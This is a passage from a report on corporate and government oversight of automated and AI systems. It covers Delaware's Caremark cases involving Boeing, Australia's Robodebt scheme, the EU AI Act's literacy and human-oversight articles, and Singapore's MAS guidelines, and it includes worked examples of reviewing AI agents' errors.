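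In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Food safety was essential to the company, yet its board allegedly had no system for monitoring it. Under *Marchand*, directors must make a particular effort to monitor "mission-critical" risks, those on which the whole business depends. For Boeing, these clearly include aircraft safety.

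The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run the company. The case concerned the head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored sexual harassment. According to *Duty of Supervision and GenAI* (2024), the court expected officers to spot warning signs, report them upwards and deal with those in their own area. An officer's duty is usually narrower than a director's. For example, a head of procurement would have to respond to signs that a purchasing agent was breaking the law, but would not normally have to monitor the company's hiring software.

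Shareholders seldom win these cases, because they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. As Zurn explains, even gross negligence is not enough. Courts also give directors much more freedom over business risks, such as how fast to raise production, than over legal risks. Shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the claim itself, unless too many directors are unable to judge the request impartially. Many suits fail at that point, before shareholders can question directors under oath.

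Courts do allow some oversight claims to proceed. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed one against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) called the decision rare. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company. The parties settled on the second day.

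### A better-informed board and another accident

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers did not record the removal or have the finished job inspected.

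Shareholders sued the directors again, but could no longer say that the board had been uninformed. The board had discussed safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and was supposed to be told of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable. 95 pages of the shareholders' complaint described reports that the directors had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and other problems. The shareholders argued that nearly all of these reports were warnings the board had ignored.

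Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that many of the reports described business risks, that others were unrelated to the missing bolts, and that management was already working on the problems it reported. At most, the reports were "yellow flags". Treating every report as a warning would also have penalised the board for asking to be informed.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* suggests that the court took a narrower view of oversight liability than in other recent cases. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, emphasise that detailed records protected the board, though their law firm represented Boeing and the defendants. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) similarly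 advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, keep escalation routes working and record how directors followed up.

This is sound legal advice, but a board can follow it and still miss something important. Boeing's directors were told in annual compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 that the FAA had sent the company notices of investigation and corrective action. The shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about. Prosecutors later said that some of the FAA's actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's policy on removing parts, the type of work that went wrong with the door plug. A director could have asked for the subject of each notice without any engineering knowledge. No one can say whether the answer would have led anyone to check the bolts.

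The 2023 report also contained a more obvious warning that workers were still certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. The rate had stayed level since 2021, and management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn treated management's continuing work on the problem as evidence against bad faith. But a director trying to prevent the next accident might have asked when the rate should start to fall and what Boeing would do if it didn't.

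### How the duty applies to AI

As of May 2026, Delaware's courts had not ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), so lawyers reason from older cases. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that directors' duty of oversight applies once a company uses AI to manage its material risks. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, stress situations in which AI is itself a mission-critical risk.

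Neither argument makes directors liable for every AI system failure. Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not change the legal standard. Directors do not need to understand how a model works internally, but they must make a good-faith effort to have it tested and supervised. They may rely on experts and vendors as long as they keep checking that this reliance is still reasonable.

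The distinction between legal and business risk will probably decide many AI cases. If an AI purchasing agent wastes money on printer paper, courts are likely to treat the loss as a business matter. If a lending agent turns down applicants because of their race, it breaks the law, and directors who knew and did nothing would face a much greater risk of liability. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could one day present the "extreme hypothetical" that a Delaware judge mentioned in a 2022 cybersecurity case. But the same judge noted that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

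Matera also raises a problem that Boeing's directors did not have to the same degree. Companies increasingly use AI to decide which complaints, transactions or security alerts people see. If the model misses a risk, the board receives no warning and cannot be accused of ignoring one. Directors then need to watch for signs that the monitoring itself is failing, such as a regulator's inquiry into something the model had not flagged. Matera warns that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a rise. Human reporting raises a similar question. In December 2023 Boeing's safety committee learned that employees had filed fewer reports through the company's Speak Up programme than in the previous year. The directors could not tell from the total alone whether the factories had fewer problems or employees had become less willing to report them.

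Preventing harm to the company and the public is a better reason for directors to learn these skills than fear of a lawsuit, since courts will seldom find them liable. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation to settle a criminal charge over the MAX. After the door plug accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

### Finding what a board report leaves out

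These cases call for skill in deciding what information should reach the board and in noticing what is missing from it. Suppose a maker of children's car seats lets an AI agent buy its supplies. In one quarter the agent places 20,000 orders, and the board learns that 99.8% were correct, compared with 99.5% when clerks did the work. The agent has also saved an average of €4 per order.

All of this is true. Of the 40 wrong orders, 39 were mistakes like ordering too much printer paper. The other was for a cheaper harness buckle that had not passed a crash test, and the factory fitted it to 3,000 seats before an inspector noticed. That order barely changes the error rate, and because the buckle was cheaper, the order slightly raises the average saving.

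Only 200 of the orders were for safety-critical parts, so the error rate for those was 0.5%, more than twice the overall rate. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on one failure. If each order carries the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. Even if the quarter had had no failures, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*.

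| Line in the report | What directors cannot tell from it | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% of orders were correct | How serious the other 0.2% were | Errors grouped by severity, with an account of the worst |
| The agent makes fewer errors than clerks did | Whether this holds for safety-critical parts | Separate results for high-stakes orders, with the number of cases |
| The average saving was €4 per order | Whether any savings came from breaking a rule | A list of rule breaches, including profitable ones |
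| Staff complaints fell by a third | Whether staff have given up complaining | A summary from someone outside the project team |
| Nobody escalated an incident | Whether the buckle met the definition of an incident | The escalation threshold, and any near misses below it |

Directors should limit what they ask for. As Boeing's lawyers argued in the second case, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A board could ask for a one-page report each quarter on the agent's worst errors, its high-stakes orders and any overdue repairs, and require immediate notice of anything that could injure a customer. Someone who does not depend on the agent's success, such as an internal auditor, should choose the sample of orders used for the report.

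A trainer could turn the example into an exercise by giving directors only the favourable report and letting them request three more pieces of information. Directors will learn about the buckle if they ask for the worst order, but not if they ask for a more precise average. The debrief can then cover the reports their own board receives and who decides what goes into them.

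## Robodebt and legal and ethical judgement

The senior officials behind Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, kept it going despite repeated warnings, whereas Boeing's directors allegedly heard too little before the 737 MAX crashes. Government lawyers had doubted Robodebt's method before it began, and between 2015 and 2019 the scheme demanded money from many people who did not owe it.

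The main account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which covers the scheme from its origins to its collapse.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law ties many welfare payments to what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. The tax office's income figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had compared the two sets of figures for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

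Under Robodebt, a computer found the mismatch and the department asked the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit. This simple automated rule used no machine learning, and anyone with a calculator could have checked it.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. From January to June she receives an unemployment benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully declares that she earns nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

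She earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, but the system averages it over all 26 fortnights in the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, a total of A$5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the demand comes to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

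Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. It can also hide a real overpayment. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight without reporting it during the half of the year she claimed the benefit, and nothing during the other half, her average would have been A$500, and the system would have missed more than half of what she owed.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that income averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide. He had warned about the practice in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

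### The scale of the scheme

The department ran pilots in 2015 and launched the full online system in September 2016, when it started sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission reported that the government instead refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These figures cover every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so some of the people involved may have owed something, but nobody can say how much because the department never collected the evidence.

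Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. They received about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that some of them argued the settlement had been unfair after further evidence emerged. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026. It also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and payments that need individual assessment are expected to start only in mid-2028.

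### What senior officials knew

In late 2014, Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Lawyers there advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. A former director at Social Services later testified that the legal advice was "black and white", SBS reported. Even if the lawyers had said only that averaging might be unlawful, an executive had good reason to get a firm answer before approving hundreds of thousands of reviews.

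In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The proposal still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from about A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Those figures should have led someone to ask how Human Services could still save that much if it had really dropped the method that caused the legal problem.

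Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) offered an explanation of why Social Services had stopped objecting. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, while intending that it would. The Royal Commission had not found it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed. *Operation Myrtleford* accepted that such assurances had persuaded Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, but criticised her for not making sure Human Services kept to them.

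By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the national council of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers publicly defended it as a way to recover taxpayers' money.

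The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new internal legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, though the lawyer cited no legislation or case in support. The department gave the Ombudsman this advice but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem.

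In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited his report whenever anyone questioned whether the scheme was lawful. The report falsely reassured them, much as the supporting certificates had falsely reassured Knight Capital's chief executive.

The tribunal provided a more independent check. Some recipients appealed, and tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove an overpayment. Human Services disagreed with these decisions but did not refer them to Social Services for a possible appeal. It corrected the individual cases and kept averaging other recipients' income. Because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, few outsiders could see the pattern.

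Social Services finally sought outside advice in 2018. In August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft stating that the law did not permit the practice. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. In November 2019, fifteen months after the draft arrived, the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging.

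The Royal Commission recommended that both departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. This rule is useful for any company, because a worrying draft is easy to ignore when nobody has to decide what to do with it.

### Findings against officials, and their replies

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. It named only the two former heads of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell, who led the department until 2017, had 12 breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice, failing to respond adequately to public criticism, and allowing a culture that kept staff from properly considering problems with the scheme. Her successor, Renée Leon, had 13, including telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position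 was "not uncertain", and being slow to seek the Solicitor-General's advice and to act on it.

The Commission did not uphold allegations that Campbell had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice. She rejected all the findings against her and said she had relied on advice from Social Services, according to CPSU's *Union calls for Kathryn Campbell to lose APS honour*. Information Age's *Failure of government* reported that she called herself a "scapegoat".

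The corruption investigation of 2026 was narrower. The Royal Commission had referred six people, including Campbell and Morrison. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015, and that Wilson did so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four. They accepted Morrison's evidence that he had relied on his department and the Cabinet process, in which Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. They referred no one for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

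Morrison's defence is understandable, since a minister or chief executive with 51 proposals to read has to trust other people's checks. But if Campbell's account is right, her department was relying on Social Services while Social Services was relying on assurances from her department. Executives can break this kind of circular reliance by asking who last checked the point directly and requesting a copy of what that person wrote.

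### Law, complaints and pressure

An executive could have questioned Robodebt without being a lawyer or a programmer. It would have helped a lot to ask which law allowed the department to treat an average as someone's income, and what would happen to a person who worked for only half the year. The second question might have exposed the flaw within minutes.

Officials also had to ask who would fail to answer the letters, and why. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some had moved house, and others could not use the website or get payslips from a former employer. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, yet the scheme reached back about five years. Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Not replying was therefore very weak evidence that someone owed money, but the system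 treated it as sufficient.

Complaints can show how an error happens, and one set of payslips like those in the example would have shown that the rule could produce a false debt. Complaints are easy to dismiss, though, because the people who complain are not a representative sample, and ten complaints among 20,000 letters cannot establish an error rate. The next step would have been to estimate that rate by picking 200 averaged debts at random and obtaining the payslips from employers. If 60 of those debts were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 24% and 37%. The tribunal decisions were even more informative than the complaints, because the members' reasoning applied to every debt that relied on averaging alone.

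Resisting pressure to defend the programme was probably harder than any of this. By 2017 ministers had promised savings and attacked critics, so an official who admitted the flaw would have embarrassed both them and the department. The Australian Public Service Commission found that even very experienced public servants were unable or unwilling to have difficult conversations with colleagues and ministers. Its commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, also criticised officials who wrote "we need to discuss" in an email so that they could later deny knowing about a problem. He rejected "but I wasn't told" as an excuse because he thinks public servants should be curious by default.

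### Can training teach this judgement?

Research on ethics training is somewhat encouraging, but the effects are modest. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) combined results from 25 programmes and found minimal improvement in ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know* (2017), which covered company training as well as business school courses, found that focused, professional programmes taught as workshops were especially effective.

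Results also vary by teaching method. Researchers who grouped ethics courses by approach estimated an improvement of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31) for general discussion and 0.37 for training in following norms, considerably less than for the best approaches. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person trained through general discussion would score higher than about 62% of untrained people, and the average person trained in following norms would score higher than about 64%. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

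Those scores may be weak evidence of conduct at work. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of 75 effects from 30 studies, concluded that researchers should examine different learning outcomes separately. Someone can learn to recognise a conflict of interest without becoming more willing to tell a minister that a popular programme is unlawful. That willingness matters much more here, and a test at the end of a course measures it poorly.

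A sceptic could argue that Robodebt's officials mostly knew right from wrong, and that incentives and fear of their superiors decided what they did. A good deal of evidence supports this view. The Australian Public Service Commission noted that front-line and junior staff had properly raised concerns and that senior people had not listened. It also found that one of Campbell's deputies had behaved aggressively and abusively. Officials risked fairly little personally by going along with the scheme, since the Commission could not penalise people who had already left, including both former department heads.

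The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, along with a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from a superior. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the government from approving the scheme without new legislation. The Royal Commission recommended that officials attach any legal advice on the need for legislation to proposals that go to Cabinet. This protects people who know the law but are afraid to speak, because they no longer have to choose whether to mention the problem.

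The sceptic's argument is therefore a better reason to train executives than to train their staff. Executives set the deadlines and decide what happens to an employee who brings bad news, so they create many of the incentives that other people face. An executive could practise hearing bad news under pressure in a role-play where they are asked to sign a letter to a regulator by five o'clock. The file would contain an old legal opinion against the programme, a newer one in its favour that cites no law, and a few complaints. One colleague would press the executive to sign, while another, playing a junior lawyer, would raise a doubt quietly and only once. The debrief could cover whether the executive noticed the lawyer as well as whether they signed.

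The Royal Commission suggested a simpler form of training, in which senior staff at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, spend time serving the public on the front line. Executives might learn more about Robodebt by helping someone find five-year-old payslips than by reading another report on its savings.

### What Australia now requires for AI

Australia's policy on AI in government applies to most national agencies, with some exceptions for defence and intelligence. Each agency must name accountable officials, senior staff responsible for putting the policy into practice. Under an earlier version of the policy, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* specified that the policy did not make them responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI. An agency could therefore have a senior official accountable for the policy but nobody clearly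 accountable for a particular system.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from December 2025, deals with this gap. The APS Academy, which trains public servants, explains that every use of AI within the policy's scope must now have a named owner. Accountable officials keep a register of these owners, and the agency must share it with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. Agencies must also publish a statement on how they use AI and update it at least once a year.

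Training on responsible and ethical AI use is now mandatory for all staff. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* also tells agencies to consider annual refreshers. A foundation course for everyone can explain what AI is and where it tends to fail, but it has little room for decisions that only senior officials face, such as whether to suspend a programme their minister has just publicly defended. The research on ethics training suggests that accountable officials and system owners would benefit more from focused workshops on these decisions.

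The policy may also fail to cover a scheme like Robodebt if agencies apply it only to systems they regard as AI. Robodebt's calculation, which divided a year's income by 26, would probably not qualify as AI. The Royal Commission recommended that automated decisions of any kind come with a clear way to challenge them, a plain explanation of how they work, and published rules that independent experts can examine.

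## What European and Singaporean rules require leaders to know

Australia's training rules apply to public servants. Two recent sets of rules for companies, neither fully in effect yet, focus on different people. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, covers companies in every sector and concentrates on the people who supervise a particular system. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover only financial firms but set expectations directly for boards and senior managers.

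### AI literacy under Article 4

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and put their name on it, from deployers, which use a system in their work. Article 4 applies to both, whatever the system's level of risk. Its original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who deal with AI on their behalf.

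*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take account of what people already know, the setting in which those people use the system, and the people it affects.

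Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a 40-minute video about AI, and half of them then fail a short test. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked why the bank considered the video sufficient. The bank can now reply that it took a measure, and that the new wording doesn't require anyone to pass. The regulator could still object that a general video doesn't cover the setting, since these officers help decide who can borrow money.

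Neither version of Article 4 clearly covers executives. Both apply to "staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use" of AI systems on the company's behalf. An executive who approves an AI loan agent may never operate it, and a non-executive director is usually not an employee, though a lawyer could argue that supervising a system counts as dealing with its use. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, which may clarify this.

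### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things. For a loan agent, these might look as follows.

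| Ability under Article 14 | Example with a loan agent |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Knows that the vendor tested the agent mainly on salaried applicants, and notices a jump in refusals of self-employed people |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Reads the applicant's file before looking at the agent's recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or a better score than 70% of applicants |
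| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approves an applicant whom the agent refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halts the agent and sends waiting applications to staff |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision. It can be enough for someone to monitor the system (be "on the loop"), provided that they can step in when it matters. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can reverse the decision the next day with little harm to most applicants. But if the agent also pays out loans, the customer may have spent the money by then, so an alert overseer is not enough.

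Stopping the agent safely also takes the kind of advance planning that Knight lacked. The overseer stops one harm but causes another if halting the agent makes the bank's website reject every pending application.

The article requires only that the provider make it possible for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A person can know about the bias and still give in to it, which is why the experiments on over-reliance matter.

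### Competence, training and authority

Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider builds the system, while Article 26 covers the company that uses it, called the deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A course can provide some of the competence, but only management can provide authority and support. A loan officer whose software lets them overturn a refusal still has little real authority if their manager demands an explanation each time. Support includes time to check the agent's decisions. If the agent decides 1,200 applications a day and one officer has seven hours to check them, each gets 21 seconds. If the bank sends the officer only the most doubtful 5%, each gets seven minutes. Someone should still sample the other 95%, because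 the agent can be wrong about cases it does not mark as doubtful.

Article 26 requires executives to have training only if they oversee the system themselves. But they can hardly choose a competent overseer, or notice that the person has too little time, without understanding the overseer's job.

Most of the duties for operators, including those in Article 26, carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For a large company the higher figure is the limit, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could in theory pay €60 million. The Act does not list Article 4 among these duties and leaves penalties for breaching it to national law. People can also ask for an explanation of an individual decision based on one of the listed high-risk uses, so someone at the bank has to be able to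 explain such decisions.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed that to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

The amendment also explains a grace period. If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, further copies can be exempt from the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. A bank that launched its loan agent in November 2027 to qualify would probably gain little, because companies often replace the language model inside an agent, and a significant change to the design ends the exemption.

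### Singapore's expectations of boards and senior managers

MAS has four main expectations. The first is that boards and senior management oversee AI risks effectively and make clear who is accountable for what (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). This includes setting a risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amount of risk the firm will accept, and policies and procedures for keeping within it. The other three are to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026).

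Setting a risk appetite takes skill. If a board declares only a "low appetite for unfair lending", the loan officer has nothing to act on. The board could instead require an experienced officer to recheck 400 randomly chosen refusals each month, and suspend the agent's power to refuse loans if more than eight were wrong. If 1% of all refusals were wrong, this rule would suspend the agent by chance in about 2% of months. If 4% were wrong, it would catch the problem in about 98% of months. Directors do not need to do this calculation themselves, but they should ask for both figures before agreeing to a threshold.

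Financial firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, if the firms use it in their services, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank's managers therefore need to know whether the vendor will tell them before it changes the model, and whether they can test the agent and see its records. Without this knowledge, a supplier's product could surprise them as badly as one did PocketOS.

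Under the AI Act, a bank that uses a general-purpose assistant to decide loans can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on heavier duties. The amended Article 25 then requires the original provider to share information, including the system's known limitations and how it fails, unless that provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Before approving the purchase, an executive should ask whether the provider has made such a statement.

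MAS is phasing in the guidelines. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and the firm's capabilities take effect on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Directors therefore need to learn about AI in time for the 2027 date, a year before the firm must have all the detailed controls in place.

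The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. In July 2026, it began working with financial firms on safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Firms also have the MindForge consortium's Executive Handbook, which Linklaters describes as a companion to the guidelines (*Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*).

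### The legal force of guidelines

Unlike the AI Act, MAS guidelines are not law. MAS sets binding requirements in other documents, such as notices. Breaking a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows it can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. Banks depend on MAS for licences and approvals, so their managers are unlikely to treat the guidelines as optional.

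The MAS guidelines are demanding even though they carry no fines. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing on Conventus Law about the 2025 draft, found it generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but still expected it to require major compliance work. MAS can also raise a concern with a bank's management before anyone has suffered harm, whereas Delaware's duty of oversight is usually enforced against directors through a lawsuit after the harm.

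### Who needs training at one bank

Suppose a bank uses the same agent to decide personal loans in Ireland and Singapore. Lending is a natural place for close supervision, and the Singaporean bank DBS counts credit among its high-impact uses of AI, according to *How Singapore's business leaders are positioning AI governance* (Loh, 2026). The Singapore column below is partly inference, based on what each person would need to know to carry out their responsibilities.

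| Person | Ireland, under the AI Act | Singapore, under the MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer overseeing the agent | Training to monitor, interpret, overrule and stop this agent | Training suited to the agent's risks, as part of the firm's capabilities |
| Head of lending | Support for AI literacy, and the officer's training too if they oversee the agent themselves | Training to set controls, assign responsibility and question the vendor |
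| Director | No clear requirement | Training to set the risk appetite and judge whether managers keep to it |
| Vendor's staff running the agent for the bank | Support for AI literacy, because they act on the bank's behalf | Training through the vendor, which the bank's managers need to be able to check |

The Irish bank could comply with Article 26 by training its loan officers thoroughly, even if its directors approved the agent without understanding it. The Singaporean bank has the opposite weakness, at least until October 2028. Its board could have an excellent risk policy while its loan officers can't tell what a score of 70 means. A sensible bank would train both groups on the same cases, so that officers and directors agree on what should trigger a suspension.

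The AI Act classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so an agent that lends only to companies would normally fall outside that category. Article 4 would then be the Act's main training requirement. The MAS guidelines would still apply, with the amount of oversight depending on the risk.

Directors of the Irish bank do have training duties under another law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires members of a bank's management body to keep up their knowledge of technology risk, including through regular training, and an AI agent clearly brings such risk. But the law covers the financial sector, so it doesn't apply to the directors of a supermarket chain whose agent screens job applicants.

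### For and against the softer Article 4

The European Union gave two main reasons for softening Article 4. Companies and other interested parties had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The duty could burden even a bakery that used a chatbot to answer emails. The old wording was also vague because nobody had defined a "sufficient" level of literacy. A cautious company might therefore have bought certificates for everyone to protect itself from a regulator, even if the course taught nothing useful.

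The new wording is no clearer, which weakens the argument that the original was too vague. A company that did not know what counted as sufficient literacy now has to work out what counts as supporting it. The change mostly lowers the standard. The original was already fairly flexible, since it asked companies to do their best and to take account of how they used AI. A bakery could probably have met it with an hour's conversation about the mistakes its chatbot makes.

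Lawmakers could have helped small firms without relaxing the Article 4 duty for everyone. Elsewhere in the same regulation, they let small and medium-sized companies submit simpler technical documentation and adapt their quality management to their size. They justified the change to Article 4 largely by the burden on small businesses, but it also relieves a bank with 50,000 staff.

The amendment's supporters can fairly reply that Article 26 still imposes a stricter duty for the systems most likely to do serious harm. Training everyone to the same level might also draw money away from the few people who need to know a system well. Both points would be stronger if Article 26 already applied, but the same regulation postponed it by 16 months. Until December 2027, the Irish bank can run its loan agent with the softened Article 4 as the AI Act's only training requirement.

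According to the regulation's preamble, AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies whatever the law requires. IBM's survey gives some reason to doubt that companies will act on this, since most of the executives were willing, within limits, to deploy AI before their governance was ready. A better amendment would have kept larger companies' duty to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy and explicitly applied it to the executives who approve AI systems, since neither the original nor the amended version clearly covers them.

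## Experiments on AI knowledge and over-reliance

Europe's literacy duty and Singapore's guidelines both rest on the assumption that people who learn about AI will supervise it better. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on physicians and students. In several experiments, knowing that AI makes mistakes did little to help people catch them. Practice in which the system failed has produced better results, though the evidence is narrow.

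### Three views of what leaders need

The Swiss business school IMD says in *Six new AI imperatives for every CEO and Board* (2026) that boards face a rising standard of AI competence because "you cannot govern what you do not understand." It expects directors to be able to read a register of model risks, question a business case, and tell a properly governed system from one that has merely been launched. It adds that a board that can't evaluate an AI strategy has no sound basis for evaluating the chief executive who proposes it.

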